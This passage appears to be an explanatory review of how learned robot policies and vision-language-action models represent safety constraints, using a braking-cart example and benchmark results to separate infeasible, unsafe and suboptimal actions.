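# How learned robot controllers represent safety constraints and distinguish infeasible from unsafe actions

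## Infeasible, unsafe and suboptimal actions: the terms and an example

A robot controller is the program that turns what a robot senses into what its motors do next. For most of the history of robotics, engineers wrote controllers by hand and coded limits, such as a top speed or a zone the arm must not enter, as explicit numbers. A learned controller, or *policy*, is trained on data to map observations to actions, and its limits are often not stored in any identifiable place. If a policy completes a thousand trials without hitting anything, it may have learned what makes a motion dangerous, such as the speed of the arm, the distance to the obstacle and the strength of the brakes. Or it may have learned only to avoid the particular motions that ended badly in training, in which case it has no information about motions that nobody tried. These two kinds of policy can behave identically as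 long as the scene stays the same.

Good behaviour in training is weak evidence for the better of these two cases. In an experiment in *X-Safe* (2026), a robot arm learned a pick-and-place task from 100 demonstrations in a scene without obstacles. The experimenters then placed a cylinder in its usual path, and the policy hit it in every run, sometimes hard enough to knock it over. This is perhaps unsurprising, because the demonstrations contained nothing to avoid. *ActSafeGuard* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure that is harder to excuse. π0.5, a large general-purpose policy from Physical Intelligence, was trained on demonstrations that all stayed within a set of joint limits, but it kept to those limits on only 51.42% of its steps in simulation.

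### How policies learn

In imitation learning, a policy learns from examples of the task done well. In the most common form, behaviour cloning, a person steers the robot through the task, usually by remote control, while a computer records the robot's observations and actions at each moment. Training then adjusts the policy's parameters to make the recorded actions as probable as possible given the observations. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* that this method pairs every input with a demonstrated action, and that some data pipelines remove the moments when the robot stands still. The policy therefore gets no examples of actions labelled as forbidden.

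In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial, usually in simulation. After each step it receives a number, the *reward*, that measures how well the step served the task. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. To prevent collisions, designers often subtract a penalty from the reward whenever one occurs. Training does include bad outcomes here, but only those the policy happened to cause.

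A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot motions. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design: an image encoder, a language model that combines the image features with the instruction, and a decoder that produces the motor commands. The first two parts learn from images and text on the internet, and then the whole model learns to imitate robot demonstrations, which is called behaviour cloning. Open X-Embodiment, a widely used collection, contains about a million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot. Well-known VLAs include RT-2, OpenVLA and π0.5. Many VLAs output a *chunk*, a short sequence of future actions computed from one observation, so the robot may carry out several steps before the policy takes in a new image.

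### States, constraints and points of no return

The *state* is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next. For a cart on a straight track, the state can be just its speed and its distance from whatever lies ahead. A real robot rarely has access to the full state, so it works from an observation, such as camera images and joint readings. An *action* is the command for the next short interval, and the *dynamics* are the rule that determines the next state from the current state and the action.

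A *constraint* is a condition that must hold no matter how much reward breaking it would bring. A penalty only lowers the total reward, so a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it. If a designer subtracts 10 points for a collision and adds 12 for finishing early, a policy that collides and finishes early scores higher than one that does neither, and training will favor it.

The *failure set* contains the states in which the harm has already happened. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a car driving through a forest, where the failure set is the places where the trees stand. A car two metres from a trunk at high speed has hit nothing yet, but it can no longer avoid the tree by steering or braking, so its state is *unrecoverable*. The failure set and all the unrecoverable states together make up the *backward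 reachable tube*, named for the way it can be found by starting from failure and working back through the dynamics. In the paper's definition, a state lies outside the tube only if some way of acting keeps the robot out of the failure set permanently, even against the worst disturbance the model allows, such as wind or changed friction.

Unlike the failure set, the tube depends on the dynamics. When the road ices over, the region from which a crash is certain grows, even though the trees stay where they are.

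With these terms in place, an action can be bad in three ways.

- A *physically infeasible* action is a command that the robot cannot execute as given, because of its own body or because of the scene.
- An *unsafe* action is one that the robot can execute, and that causes failure or leads to an unrecoverable state.
- A *suboptimal* action is executable and safe, but earns less reward than another safe action would.

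### A cart and a shelf

A cart rolls towards a shelf 1.0 m away and has to stop in front of it as soon as it can. Its motor and brakes can change its speed at a rate of at most 2 m/s², and its policy issues a new command every 0.1 s. The cart needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop from speed *v* with constant braking *a*.

If the policy commands an acceleration of 5 m/s², the command is physically infeasible whether or not the shelf is there. The low-level controller, the software between the policy and the motors, typically cuts such a command down to what the hardware can deliver. The robot then ends up somewhere other than where the policy's training data implied. Li, Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Faster Imitation by Re-timing Demonstrations Within the Controller Limit*, measured the effect on a simulated arm. They sped up demonstrations by merging consecutive commands, which pushed some of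 the merged commands over the controller's limit. On one pick-and-place task, with 30%, 60% and 72% of the training examples over the limit, the retrained policies succeeded in 87%, 60% and 1% of trials, respectively. The share over the limit does not fully explain these results, because another way of merging did much worse with almost the same share and size of excess as the 30% case. The failures put nobody in danger, but the policies had been trained on data that implied movements the arm could not make.

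An infeasible command becomes dangerous when safety depends on the robot carrying it out. Suppose the cart is travelling at 2.2 m/s, 1.0 m from the shelf, and the policy chooses actions as if the cart could brake at 5 m/s². At that rate it would stop in 0.48 m. The real brakes provide only 2 m/s², so the cart needs 2.2²/(2 × 2) = 1.21 m. It is already in an unrecoverable state, although it has not hit anything yet. Even with the brakes fully on, it reaches the shelf about 0.64 s later at 0.92 m/s. The highest speed from which it could stop within 1.0 m is 2.0 m/s. In general, the cart is in the tube whenever its braking distance exceeds the distance it has left.

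Every action open to the cart is now unsafe by definition, but the choice still matters, because without braking the cart would hit the shelf at the full 2.2 m/s. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) accounts for such cases in the controller's objective. In states where some policy can avoid harm indefinitely, the controller should maximize reward without causing harm. In all other states, it should ignore reward and minimize the worst harm. After a strong push, the paper's humanoid robot gives up its balance and falls away from where a person would be standing.

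If the cart is instead moving at 1.9 m/s at the same spot, it needs 0.90 m to stop and has 1.0 m, so the state is recoverable. The policy then commands an acceleration of 2 m/s² for one step of 0.1 s, which the motor can deliver exactly. The cart covers 0.20 m and reaches 2.1 m/s, so it now needs 1.10 m to stop and has only 0.80 m. The acceleration was an unsafe action, although contact is still half a second away even under full braking. A collision log would record the failure only when the cart hits the shelf, well after the unsafe action.

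Holding the speed would also have been unsafe, because one step at a steady 1.9 m/s leaves 0.81 m and the cart needs 0.90 m to stop. The cart must brake at about 0.95 m/s² or harder during that step to still be able to stop in time. At 1.0 m/s, the same acceleration of 2 m/s² is safe, since the cart ends the step with 0.89 m left and needs 0.36 m to stop. A list of dangerous commands therefore can't capture the constraint, because whether a command is safe depends on distance, speed and braking power. With worn brakes that manage only 1.5 m/s², the cart at 1.9 m/s needs 1.20 m and can't stop in time whatever the command.

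A cart that creeps towards the shelf at 0.2 m/s takes about five seconds to arrive. Starting from rest, it could have arrived in 1.4 s by accelerating for half the distance and braking for the other half. Creeping is suboptimal because it is slower than necessary, though it breaks no limit and endangers nothing. A cart that never moves also has a perfect safety record, so a collision count is of little use without a count of finished tasks.

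Dead ends are harder to classify. In *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) describe actions that pass a safety check on the next few moves but leave the policy no way to finish the task safely. In a navigation episode that they selected, a cautious method of choosing actions stopped early with a safety cost of 3 and never reached its goal, an apple, while their own method reached it with a safety cost of 11. An action that leads to a dead end is suboptimal if the only result is an unfinished task, and unsafe if every possible continuation leads to harm. Nguyen and colleagues also stress that a dead end for one policy may not be one for another controller.

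*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) defines safety failures more broadly, counting unrecoverable task states along with physical harm and damage to objects. There is a case for this, since a robot stuck halfway through a job can itself be a hazard. But the definition also makes a screw that has rolled out of reach a safety failure. A narrower meaning of "unrecoverable", a state from which the robot can no longer stay safe, is more useful for distinguishing unsafe actions from suboptimal ones.

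### Four meanings of "infeasible"

*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) criticizes the "varying, often inconsistent, terminology" in safe reinforcement learning research on feasibility. Terminology in robotics as a whole is at least as inconsistent. "Infeasible" has at least four meanings, and a result about one of them may not apply to the others.

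"Infeasible" can mean *beyond the actuators*, as with the cart's 5 m/s². *VRA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies joint accelerations that pass the usual checks on position and speed but that the motor cannot produce from the voltage it has. The faster a joint turns, the less voltage remains for producing torque, so braking is weak at high speed and strengthens as the joint slows. The cart example simplifies this by using a constant 2 m/s². *VRA* states that its method, which removes such commands, does not guarantee safety. A command can be well within the motor's limits and still be unsafe, as the cart's fatal acceleration at 1.9 m/s was.

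"Infeasible" can also mean *outside a specified set of actions*. In the *ActSafeGuard* experiments, that set is a range of positions for each joint, with a limit on movement per step in some runs. Ma and colleagues took the bounds from the smallest and largest values in each task's demonstrations, then trimmed them to the manufacturer's limits. The same robot's first joint may therefore turn to −1.0 radian when hanging up a mug, but that position is "infeasible" when lifting a pot because no demonstrator went beyond −0.331. *ActSafeGuard* uses "unsafe" and "infeasible" almost interchangeably, although a command outside these bounds may be harmless and one within them may hit somebody's hand.

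In a third sense, a state is infeasible if a violation will follow from it, though none has happened yet. In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) use a braking task much like the cart's. They distinguish the safe set, the states in which the vehicle has not collided, from the feasible set, the states from which it never will. Their feasible set depends on the policy. A policy that never brakes harder than 1 m/s² needs 1.8 m to stop from 1.9 m/s, so the cart's state is infeasible for that policy, while a policy that uses the full brakes stops in time. A state is unrecoverable if no policy can avoid a violation from it. Hao and colleagues also call a policy infeasible if there is no state from which it stays safe.

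Finally, *an instruction* can be infeasible because it does not fit the scene, regardless of the limits of the robot's motors and brakes. Jang and colleagues call an instruction infeasible if it names an object missing from the scene, or an action that the robot cannot perform on an object that is there.

Some definitions of "feasible" mix these meanings. *FeasibleCap* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a hand-held gripper for recording demonstrations without a robot, with a phone that warns the user when the intended robot could not follow the motion. A pose counts as feasible if the arm can reach it without exceeding any joint's top speed or colliding with itself. The limits on reach and speed concern what the robot can do, while the rule against self-collision prevents damage. This mixture does no harm when the labels are used only to decide which recordings to keep, but a model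 trained on these labels alone could not tell actions the robot is unable to perform from those that are unsafe.

From here on, each meaning has a name of its own.

| Meaning of "infeasible" | With the cart | Name used |
|---|---|---|
| A command beyond what the body or the scene allows | Accelerate at 5 m/s² | Physically infeasible action |
| A command outside a set that somebody specified | Accelerate at 1.5 m/s² when the operator has set a cap of 1 m/s² | Action outside the specified limits |
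| A state from which no action can prevent failure | 1.0 m from the shelf at 2.2 m/s | Unrecoverable state |
| A request that does not fit the scene or the robot | "Park behind the second shelf", where there is only one | Instruction that the robot cannot carry out |

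## What a controller can learn from observed outcomes

A policy can learn to distinguish infeasible, unsafe and suboptimal actions only if its training data reflects the difference. Most of that data takes one of four forms, each of which records only part of what happened: demonstrations, success or failure labels, rewards that include penalties, and *episodes* (single attempts at a task) that end at the first violation.

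### What each training signal records

A demonstration doesn't record which actions the operator rejected, or why. If the arm swings wide around one corner of a table in every demonstration, the corner may be out of reach, the arm might hit a lamp there, or the wide swing may be faster. Behaviour cloning learns the wide swing in each case, and the recordings don't show whether the arm could cut the corner if the lamp were removed.

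A success or failure label adds bad outcomes to the data, but it is a single bit for a whole episode. A robot that receives 50 commands a second for 200 seconds carries out 10,000 commands, and the learning algorithm has to determine which ones caused the result, a problem called *credit assignment*. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot that struggles to insert an espresso machine's portafilter, the handled basket for the ground coffee, because it gripped the portafilter incorrectly earlier.

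A penalty in the reward can show when a bad event happened, but training maximizes only the sum of the rewards. If a collision subtracts 10 points and each second of delay subtracts 1, a total of −10 can mean one collision or ten seconds of delay, and training treats the two as equally bad.

Many simulators end the episode at a violation. Whether this discourages the violation depends on the other rewards. A robot that earns a point for every step it works loses all its future points when the episode ends. But a robot that loses a point for every step until it finishes scores higher by crashing at step 50 (−50) than by finishing cleanly at step 300 (−300). Designers therefore add a penalty for the violation itself. Ending the episode also discards whatever would have followed, including how bad the harm was. A cart that hits a shelf at 0.9 m/s leaves the same record as one that hits it at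 2.2 m/s unless somebody logs the speed.

### Success and failure labels in π∗0.6

Physical Intelligence used success and failure labels to train π∗0.6, a VLA, on real two-armed robots that make espresso, fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. The paper *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the training method, which repeats four steps.

1. The robot attempts the task, sometimes with a person who takes over to correct it. Human raters judge each episode on several quality criteria, and the team combines their judgements into one label, success or failure.
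2. The label determines the reward. Every step costs 1 point, the last step of a successful episode costs nothing, and the last step of a failed one costs a large constant, C_fail.
3. A second network, the *value function*, learns to predict the total reward still to come from the camera images and the instruction. In an episode that is going to succeed, this is minus the number of steps left.
4. Each action receives an *advantage*: the reward over the next 50 steps, plus the predicted value at the end of them, minus the predicted value at the start. If the advantage is above a threshold, the action gets the text "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". The policy trains on all the actions with this text as an extra input. In use, the input is always "positive".

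The method improves reliability and speed. On espresso and varied laundry, the final policy completed more than twice as many items per hour as the same model fine-tuned on demonstrations, and failed about half as often. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

The labels record much less than the raters saw. An espresso episode counts as a success if the robot completes every step within 200 seconds without a critical mistake, such as dropping the portafilter or spilling the coffee. A perfect espresso served after 210 seconds is a failure and receives the same penalty, C_fail, as a spill. Box assembly has a limit of 600 seconds, and most failures there happened because the robot ran out of time. The reward distinguishes fast successes from slow ones, but it has no separate term for damage in failed episodes.

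The label "Advantage: negative" is even broader. The team generally set the threshold so that about 40% of the newly collected data counted as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, where the policy was reliable but slow, they lowered the share to about 10%. About 90% of that data was therefore labeled negative, and most of it must have been harmless, since the robot was already succeeding nearly every time. Human corrections always count as positive, so for them the label records who was in control.

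The value function is more informative than the label it learns from, because it can show when a setback occurred. In the published version of the paper, Amin and colleagues show an episode in which the robot opens a fridge and tips over a water filter, and another in which an arm crumples a folded shirt before the robot recovers and finishes. The advantage is negative at both moments. The network has evidently learned to recognize a spill or a crumpled shirt as a setback, but it rates both on a single scale of expected progress.

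The same paper tests whether labels can remove one specific failure. The experimenters laid out a T-shirt in a way that often led the earlier policy to fold it with the collar facing down, and counted only folds with the collar up as successes. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. This is good evidence that outcome labels can eliminate a frequent mistake, but weaker evidence that the policy learned anything general about collars, because every trial used the same orange shirt in the same starting position. The method also can't label a failure that never occurs during data collection.

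*π0.7* (2026) describes a successor model trained with richer labels on demonstrations, failed episodes and data collected by π∗0.6. The labels give the episode's length, a quality score from 1 to 5, and the segments in which the robot made a mistake, such as a failed grasp or the wrong subtask. In use, the instruction asks for a fast episode, quality 5 and no mistakes. The labels now distinguish a slow episode from a botched one, although the paper notes that fast episodes often contain fewer mistakes as well. None of the labels it lists separates a mistake that hurts somebody from one that wastes time, or marks a command as impossible. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced in October that outside developers could fine-tune the company's latest models on their own data, so what such a model learns about harm will partly depend on what those developers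 record.

### How different failures become the same record

A robot that has one minute to put a glass on a shelf can fail in different ways. In one episode, the shelf is 10 cm beyond its reach, so the command is infeasible. In another, the robot knocks the glass to the floor, which is unsafe. In a third, it takes a roundabout route and runs out of time, which is suboptimal. A person watching would see these differences, but all three episodes are labeled "failed" in the training data.

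A success label counts running out of time and breaking something as the same failure, even though fixing one can worsen the other. Moving faster would help a robot that runs out of time on a roundabout route, but it would also make breakages more likely. The label can also rank a policy that breaks things above one that doesn't. A policy that runs out of time in 10% of its episodes and never breaks anything has a success rate of 90%, while one that breaks a glass in 8% of its episodes and otherwise succeeds has a rate of 92%.

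A network doesn't need to distinguish the three cases to predict the label, although the camera images show the broken glass and a large network may well represent it internally.

Categories can also merge without human labels. If a cart's motor can deliver only 2 m/s², a command to accelerate at 5 m/s² produces the same motion and the same reward as a command of 2 m/s². A network trained on outcomes will learn to value the two commands equally, which is correct until the hardware changes. For example, if the cart is moving at 1.5 m/s, 1.0 m from a shelf, and can brake at 2 m/s², then after 0.1 s of the 5 m/s² command, which the motor limits to 2 m/s², it has 0.84 m left and needs 0.72 m to stop. If a mechanic then fits a motor that can deliver 5 m/s² but doesn't change the brakes, the same command leaves the cart with about 0.83 m and a stopping distance of 1.0 m, so it is certain to crash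 even though the command had never caused a crash before.

Logging both the commanded and the measured acceleration would have been an easy way to detect the clipping. However, a mismatch between the two does not always mean that the command was clipped, because it also appears when a robot pushes against a wall or a person.

### A penalty is a price

A designer can penalize only harm, so that breaking a glass counts as worse than delivering it late. But the penalty is still added to the same total as the reward. Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut worth 1 point, with a 5% chance of bumping into somebody, or a safe route worth 0.8 points. With a penalty P for contact, the shortcut is worth 1 − 0.05P on average. The safe route is better for the robot if 1 − 0.05P < 0.8, so P must be greater than 4.

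Now the operator doubles the reward for deliveries. The condition becomes 2 − 0.05P < 1.6, so P must exceed 8. A penalty of 5 is no longer enough, even though the shortcut is as dangerous as before.

The penalty lowers the expected reward of each trip through the shortcut by 0.05P, so a policy that maximizes the total will use the shortcut whenever the gain is larger. The penalty needed to deter the shortcut grows as contact becomes rarer. If the chance of contact is 1%, P must exceed 20, and if it is 0.01%, P must exceed 2,000. A constraint against taking any route with an avoidable risk of contact would still hold after the change in delivery rewards.

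### When a large enough penalty works as a constraint

As long as the rewards stay fixed, though, any penalty above 4 keeps the robot off the shortcut as reliably as a ban would. A threshold of this kind exists in many problems, and for simple ones it takes only a few lines to find. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) treats an unsafe state as a trap that the robot never leaves and that costs it C points at every step. Let the ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max per step, and suppose that harm follows an unsafe action within H steps. The most the robot can earn after such an action is r_max for H steps and −C from then on, which comes to

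[r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H] / (1 − γ).

If it acts safely and stays safe, it earns at least r_min / (1 − γ). The safe action is therefore always better if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, the penalty C must exceed about 1.9 if harm follows within 10 steps, and about 193 if it can take 50. The required penalty rises steeply because discounting shrinks distant penalties along with distant rewards.

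*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves more generally that, above some finite penalty, every controller that maximizes the penalized reward avoids failure and earns as much as the best controller that always avoids failure. In theory, raising the penalty further does no harm, because a higher penalty lowers the value of unrecoverable states but doesn't change the value of recoverable states for a controller that never fails. Once the penalty is high enough, a controller always earns less by leaving the recoverable states than by staying in them.

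How high the penalty must be depends heavily on the reward. In one of the paper's simulations, a satellite has to hold its orbit without crashing or drifting out of radio range. When it earned a reward only for resting at the target point, any penalty above zero was enough. When it earned 1 point for being near the right height at any speed, it could collect points on the way to a certain crash, and the penalty had to reach 111. A reward that subtracted points for moving fast and using the thruster required a penalty of 136. Massiani and colleagues advise designers to penalize the earliest event that makes failure inevitable, because waiting for the failure itself raises the penalty needed.

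The proof assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, that rewards are bounded, that failure follows within a bounded time once it has become inevitable, and that the robot starts in a recoverable state. It also assumes that the tolerated risk is zero. This last assumption matters for robots that work around people, because an operator may have to accept a small risk. Suppose the delivery company accepts a 0.5% chance of contact per trip. The most profitable policy within that limit takes the shortcut on one trip in ten. No penalty reliably produces this policy, because the robot always takes the shortcut if the penalty is below 4 and never takes it if the penalty is above 4, while at exactly 4 every mixture of the two routes scores the same. Massiani and colleagues prove the point with an example of the same form. If even the "safe" route carries a 0.1% risk,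 a penalty above 800 makes standing still the best choice.

The paper expects the result to carry over to random disturbances as long as some way of acting stays safe against all of them. It leaves the question open for neural networks, whose estimates for neighbouring states are linked, so lowering the value of an unrecoverable state may also lower the value of a recoverable one. Very large penalties can also make training unstable or discourage exploration. Even so, penalty methods did better than a dedicated algorithm for constrained reinforcement learning in a benchmark that the paper cites. For a system like π∗0.6, which combines camera images, real-world noise and large networks, a big C_fail is a sensible but unproven rule of thumb.

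### Constraints that are accurate only where it matters

A different approach is to learn the constraint itself, as a set of permitted combinations of state and action, and use it to correct a policy's choices. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, prove that this set does not have to be correct everywhere to be useful.

Massiani and colleagues start from a given policy and a corrected controller that always takes the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposes. If the permitted set were perfect, the controller would take the closest safe action. To produce the same behaviour, a learned set must include that action and exclude every unsafe action at least as close to the policy's proposal. They call the excluded state-action pairs, taken over all recoverable states, the *critical set*. As long as the learned set meets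 these two requirements, its other errors don't change the controller's behaviour.

Suppose the cart is moving at 1.9 m/s, 1.0 m from the shelf, and the policy proposes holding that speed, an acceleration of 0. The cart has to brake at about 0.95 m/s² or harder to remain able to stop, so the closest safe command is −0.95 m/s². The critical set in this state consists of the unsafe commands between −0.95 and +0.95 m/s². A learned constraint that wrongly permits +2 m/s² or wrongly forbids −1.5 m/s² is harmless here, because the controller chooses −0.95 m/s², which is closer to the proposed command than either.

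In a test on a simulated hovercraft-like vehicle with a single state variable, the learned constraint missed 43% of the safe combinations, but the corrected actions differed from the best ones by 2% of the action range on average and 10% at most. The vehicle learned the constraint from 196 samples and failed four times while doing so. It needed no special exploration because following the policy led it to the parts of the critical set that it still had to rule out.

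This answers the worry that a robot may have learned only to avoid particular failures. If the policy and the robot stay the same, and the constraint excludes the whole critical set, the robot doesn't need to have learned which other actions are dangerous.

A constraint that works for one policy can fail when the policy changes. Suppose engineers retrain the cart's policy for speed and it now proposes +2 m/s² in the same state. The constraint permits this command, the controller passes it on, and the cart can no longer stop. The constraint already contained this error, but the old policy never proposed actions near it. Massiani and colleagues note that the critical set depends on the policy. In their second test, the policy chose actions at random, so every unsafe action available in a recoverable state was critical, and the vehicle had to learn practically the entire boundary between safe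 and unsafe. A VLA that samples its actions and receives new instructions all day probably lies somewhere between these two cases.

A change in the robot has a similar effect. With worn brakes, the command of −0.95 m/s² that used to be the closest safe one no longer keeps the cart safe. Confirming that a constraint excludes the critical set also requires knowing which actions are unsafe, and in these tests that knowledge came partly from the vehicle's failures. Four failures are acceptable in a simulation, but a robot that works next to people needs another source for that knowledge.

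## Tests of whether trained policies keep within safe limits

To tell whether a policy has learned a constraint or only avoids past failures, an experimenter has to change something after training that would make the two kinds of policy behave differently.

### Four tests

Each row of the table lists one change for a cart that has learned to stop in front of a shelf. With its original brakes, the cart could stop in time from speeds of up to 2.0 m/s when it was 1.0 m from the shelf.

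| Change after training | If the cart learned the constraint | If it learned to avoid past failures |
|---|---|---|
| New obstacle: a crate replaces the shelf | Stops in front of the crate | Hits the crate, unless it looks like the shelf |
| Moved boundary: the shelf stands 0.4 m nearer | Starts braking 0.4 m earlier | Brakes at the usual place and hits the shelf |
| Changed dynamics: worn brakes manage only 1.5 m/s² | Slows to 1.73 m/s or less by the 1.0 m mark | Passes the mark at up to 2.0 m/s and can't stop |
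| Higher reward for violating: arriving early earns twice as much, and training continues | Speeds up only as far as it can still stop | Starts to crash once the gain outweighs the penalty |

A cart that stops for everything it recognizes may still hit the crate if its vision network fails to register it. The test with worn brakes is fair only if the policy can observe how the cart responds to braking. Removing the shelf is a useful control, because a cart that memorized a stopping place rather than learning the constraint will still stop there instead of driving on.

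### Limits taken from the demonstrations

A policy should keep within limits that all its demonstrations respect. Ma and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot with two six-jointed arms. They collected 300 successful demonstrations for each of four tasks and used the extremes of those demonstrations as the joint limits. They then used this data to fine-tune two models, π0.5 and Fast-WAM, the second of which also learns to predict video during training. Neither model had a mechanism for enforcing the limits. The researchers ran each model for 100 new episodes per task.

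The step safety rate is the percentage of executed control steps that satisfy every constraint, so a step fails if any one of the 12 joints is outside its range.

| Task | Limits at exactly 0.000 | π0.5 | Fast-WAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a pot | 5 | 83.59% | 15.12% |
| Hang up a mug | 5 | 64.62% | 39.69% |
| Place an empty cup | 6 | 37.04% | 31.27% |
| Place a shoe | 7 | 20.43% | 5.86% |
| Average | | 51.42% | 22.99% |

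When Ma and colleagues also limited how far a joint may move in one step, the averages fell to 48.09% and 20.01%. They name three causes: the networks fit the data imperfectly, the process that turns random noise into actions adds error, and the robot drifts into states unlike those in the demonstrations. They conclude that safe training data alone does not make a policy safe at every step.

That conclusion is sound, but the percentages are weak evidence that the policies had not learned a constraint. With 12 joints, small errors add up. If each joint independently stayed in range on 94.6% of steps, all of them would be in range on only about 51%. Many of the limits are also exactly zero, probably because the joints rest there. A joint at rest then sits on its limit, and an error of 0.001 radians (0.06 degrees) counts as a violation. π0.5 complied least on the tasks with the most limits at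 zero, but Fast-WAM does not follow this pattern, and four tasks are too few to establish one.

The overshoots also seem to have mattered little for the tasks. When Ma and colleagues clipped π0.5's outputs to the limits, its average success rate went from 75.25% to 77.25%, and its actions stayed about as close to the demonstrated ones as before. Nothing in the demonstrations showed that exceeding the limits was forbidden, so a policy can't be expected to learn that from them.

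The size and direction of the overshoots would help to settle the matter, but the paper does not give the sizes. Ordinary fitting error should push a joint outwards about as often as inwards, whereas a policy that had learned a limit should err mostly on the inner side.

Fitting error can still cause accidents when the limit is real. In *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing*, Cao, Joa and Borrelli (2025) trained simulated cars to copy an expert that drives close to losing control. Small deviations at critical moments, such as a tight turn at high speed, were enough to cause a violation. The usual training objective, the squared difference from the expert's action, penalizes a deviation towards the wall as much as an equal deviation away from it. A policy trained this way on camera images never completed more than 10 consecutive laps.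 When Cao and colleagues added a penalty for actions likely to lead to an unrecoverable state, the policy completed 50, though it took 5.7 seconds per lap compared with the expert's 4.8. The safety information came from failed laps as well as successful ones, which the joint-limit experiment did not provide.

### New and moved obstacles

Policies trained in scenes without obstacles usually do badly when an obstacle appears. In *X-Safe*, the arm of one such policy hit a cylinder in every run. *VLSA* (2025) introduced SafeLIBERO, a benchmark for this situation that adds everyday objects to 16 simulated tabletop tasks. *VLPSA* (2026) reports high collision rates on SafeLIBERO for a π0.5 model fine-tuned on the original tasks.

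However, earlier training can help a policy avoid obstacles. *InfraVLA* (2026) fine-tuned a navigation model on demonstrations that contained no obstacle avoidance. On a real robot, the policy then walked around a blue bin to reach a traffic cone, and between two warning signs to reach a plant. Neither the bin nor the signs appear in the fine-tuning data, so the paper attributes the avoidance to the model's original training. The policy passed the new-obstacle test, but the evidence is only two runs.

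The best evidence that avoidance can generalize comes from *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used a motion planner to generate 19,664 collision-free demonstrations with varied obstacles, layouts, lighting and camera positions, then fine-tuned eight VLAs on them. In one set of tasks, the arm must work around objects on a table, and a run succeeds only if it involves no violation. When the objects had shapes absent from the fine-tuning data, π0.5's success rate hardly changed, from 58.0% to 56.7%. Its collision rate rose from 2.7% to 3.3%, a difference that one or two extra collisions could produce.

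Cui and colleagues also removed the obstacles as a control. π0.5 moved straight to its target, even though every demonstration for these tasks had included a detour. The paper presents this as an illustration and gives no success count, but the behavior would be hard to explain if the policy had only memorized detours.

The result does not extend to every model trained on the same data. OpenVLA-OFT had a higher success rate than π0.5 with familiar obstacles, at 65.3%, but fell to 40.0% with new ones. That drop may not reflect more collisions, because Cui and colleagues found that many failed runs in the benchmark ended with the arm hesitating, oscillating or running out of time without touching anything. π0.5 also had more trouble when the obstacle was a hand holding an object. With unfamiliar hands and objects, it collided in 12.7% of runs after training on 50 demonstrations per task and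 in 10.0% after training on 500, so ten times as much data removed only about a fifth of the collisions. A motion planner given the exact geometry had no collisions.

π0.5 had more trouble when objects were moved than when they were replaced. When Cui and colleagues rearranged the objects on the table, the collision rate rose from 2.7% to 6.3%, although the success rate fell by less than two percentage points. The policy apparently learned to go around objects in general, but did so less reliably when they were in unfamiliar places.

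*SafeDojo* (2026) tests moved obstacles more directly. It trains every policy on SafeLIBERO scenes with an obstacle near the target object, then tests it on scenes with the obstacle across the arm's path. Because the two kinds of scene differ in difficulty, we compare methods by their lead over plain fine-tuning on collision-free demonstrations. SafeVLA, a form of reinforcement learning with an explicit constraint on safety costs, led by 6.0 percentage points in safe success on the familiar placement and 6.1 on the new one. SafeDojo's own method, which trains the policy on predicted video, led by 14.3 points on the familiar placement and 6.2 on the new one.

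Safe success depends on skill at the task as well as on avoiding collisions. The per-task results also include the share of episodes without a collision. On average, SafeVLA's lead in this share shrank from 7.4 points with the familiar obstacle placement to 5.3 with the new one, while SafeDojo's shrank from 8.9 to 3.1. Therefore, only part of what both methods taught carried over to the new placement, and the rest was tied to where the obstacles had been. On one task, placing two mugs on two plates, all three policies avoided collisions in at least 90% of episodes with the familiar placement, but in only 32% to 42% with the new one.

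In *ForesightSafety-VLA*, Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark of 66 simulated scenarios with hazards such as hot surfaces, fragile objects and table edges. They varied the scene, the wording of the instruction and the camera image separately. Adding hazards and narrowing gaps in the scene reduced safety the most in all five models tested this way. Degraded images also made the motions riskier, sometimes well before the success rate collapsed. Rewording the instruction had little effect.

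These declines don't show which kind of policy the models had learned, because a narrower gap is harder to pass through even for a policy that represents the constraint perfectly. The safety violations are more informative. OpenVLA-OFT completed 48% of its tasks, and one in eight of those successes involved a violation. ACT, a smaller policy trained by imitation, completed 32%, and three in eight of those successes involved one. Violations were also more common in ACT's failures (54.4%) than in OpenVLA-OFT's (28.8%). Lyu and colleagues infer that safety depends largely on general competence in perception and control. If so, a model may become safer as it improves without having learned a constraint.

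### Sliding and blocking at obstacles

*Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) found that greater competence at robot navigation did not bring fewer collisions. It tested six published agents that follow written directions through simulated buildings. An agent succeeds if it stops within 3 m of its goal, and the standard scores do not count contact with walls or furniture on the way. The paper's benchmark, VLN-SAFE, records a collision whenever the simulator cuts a commanded forward step short.

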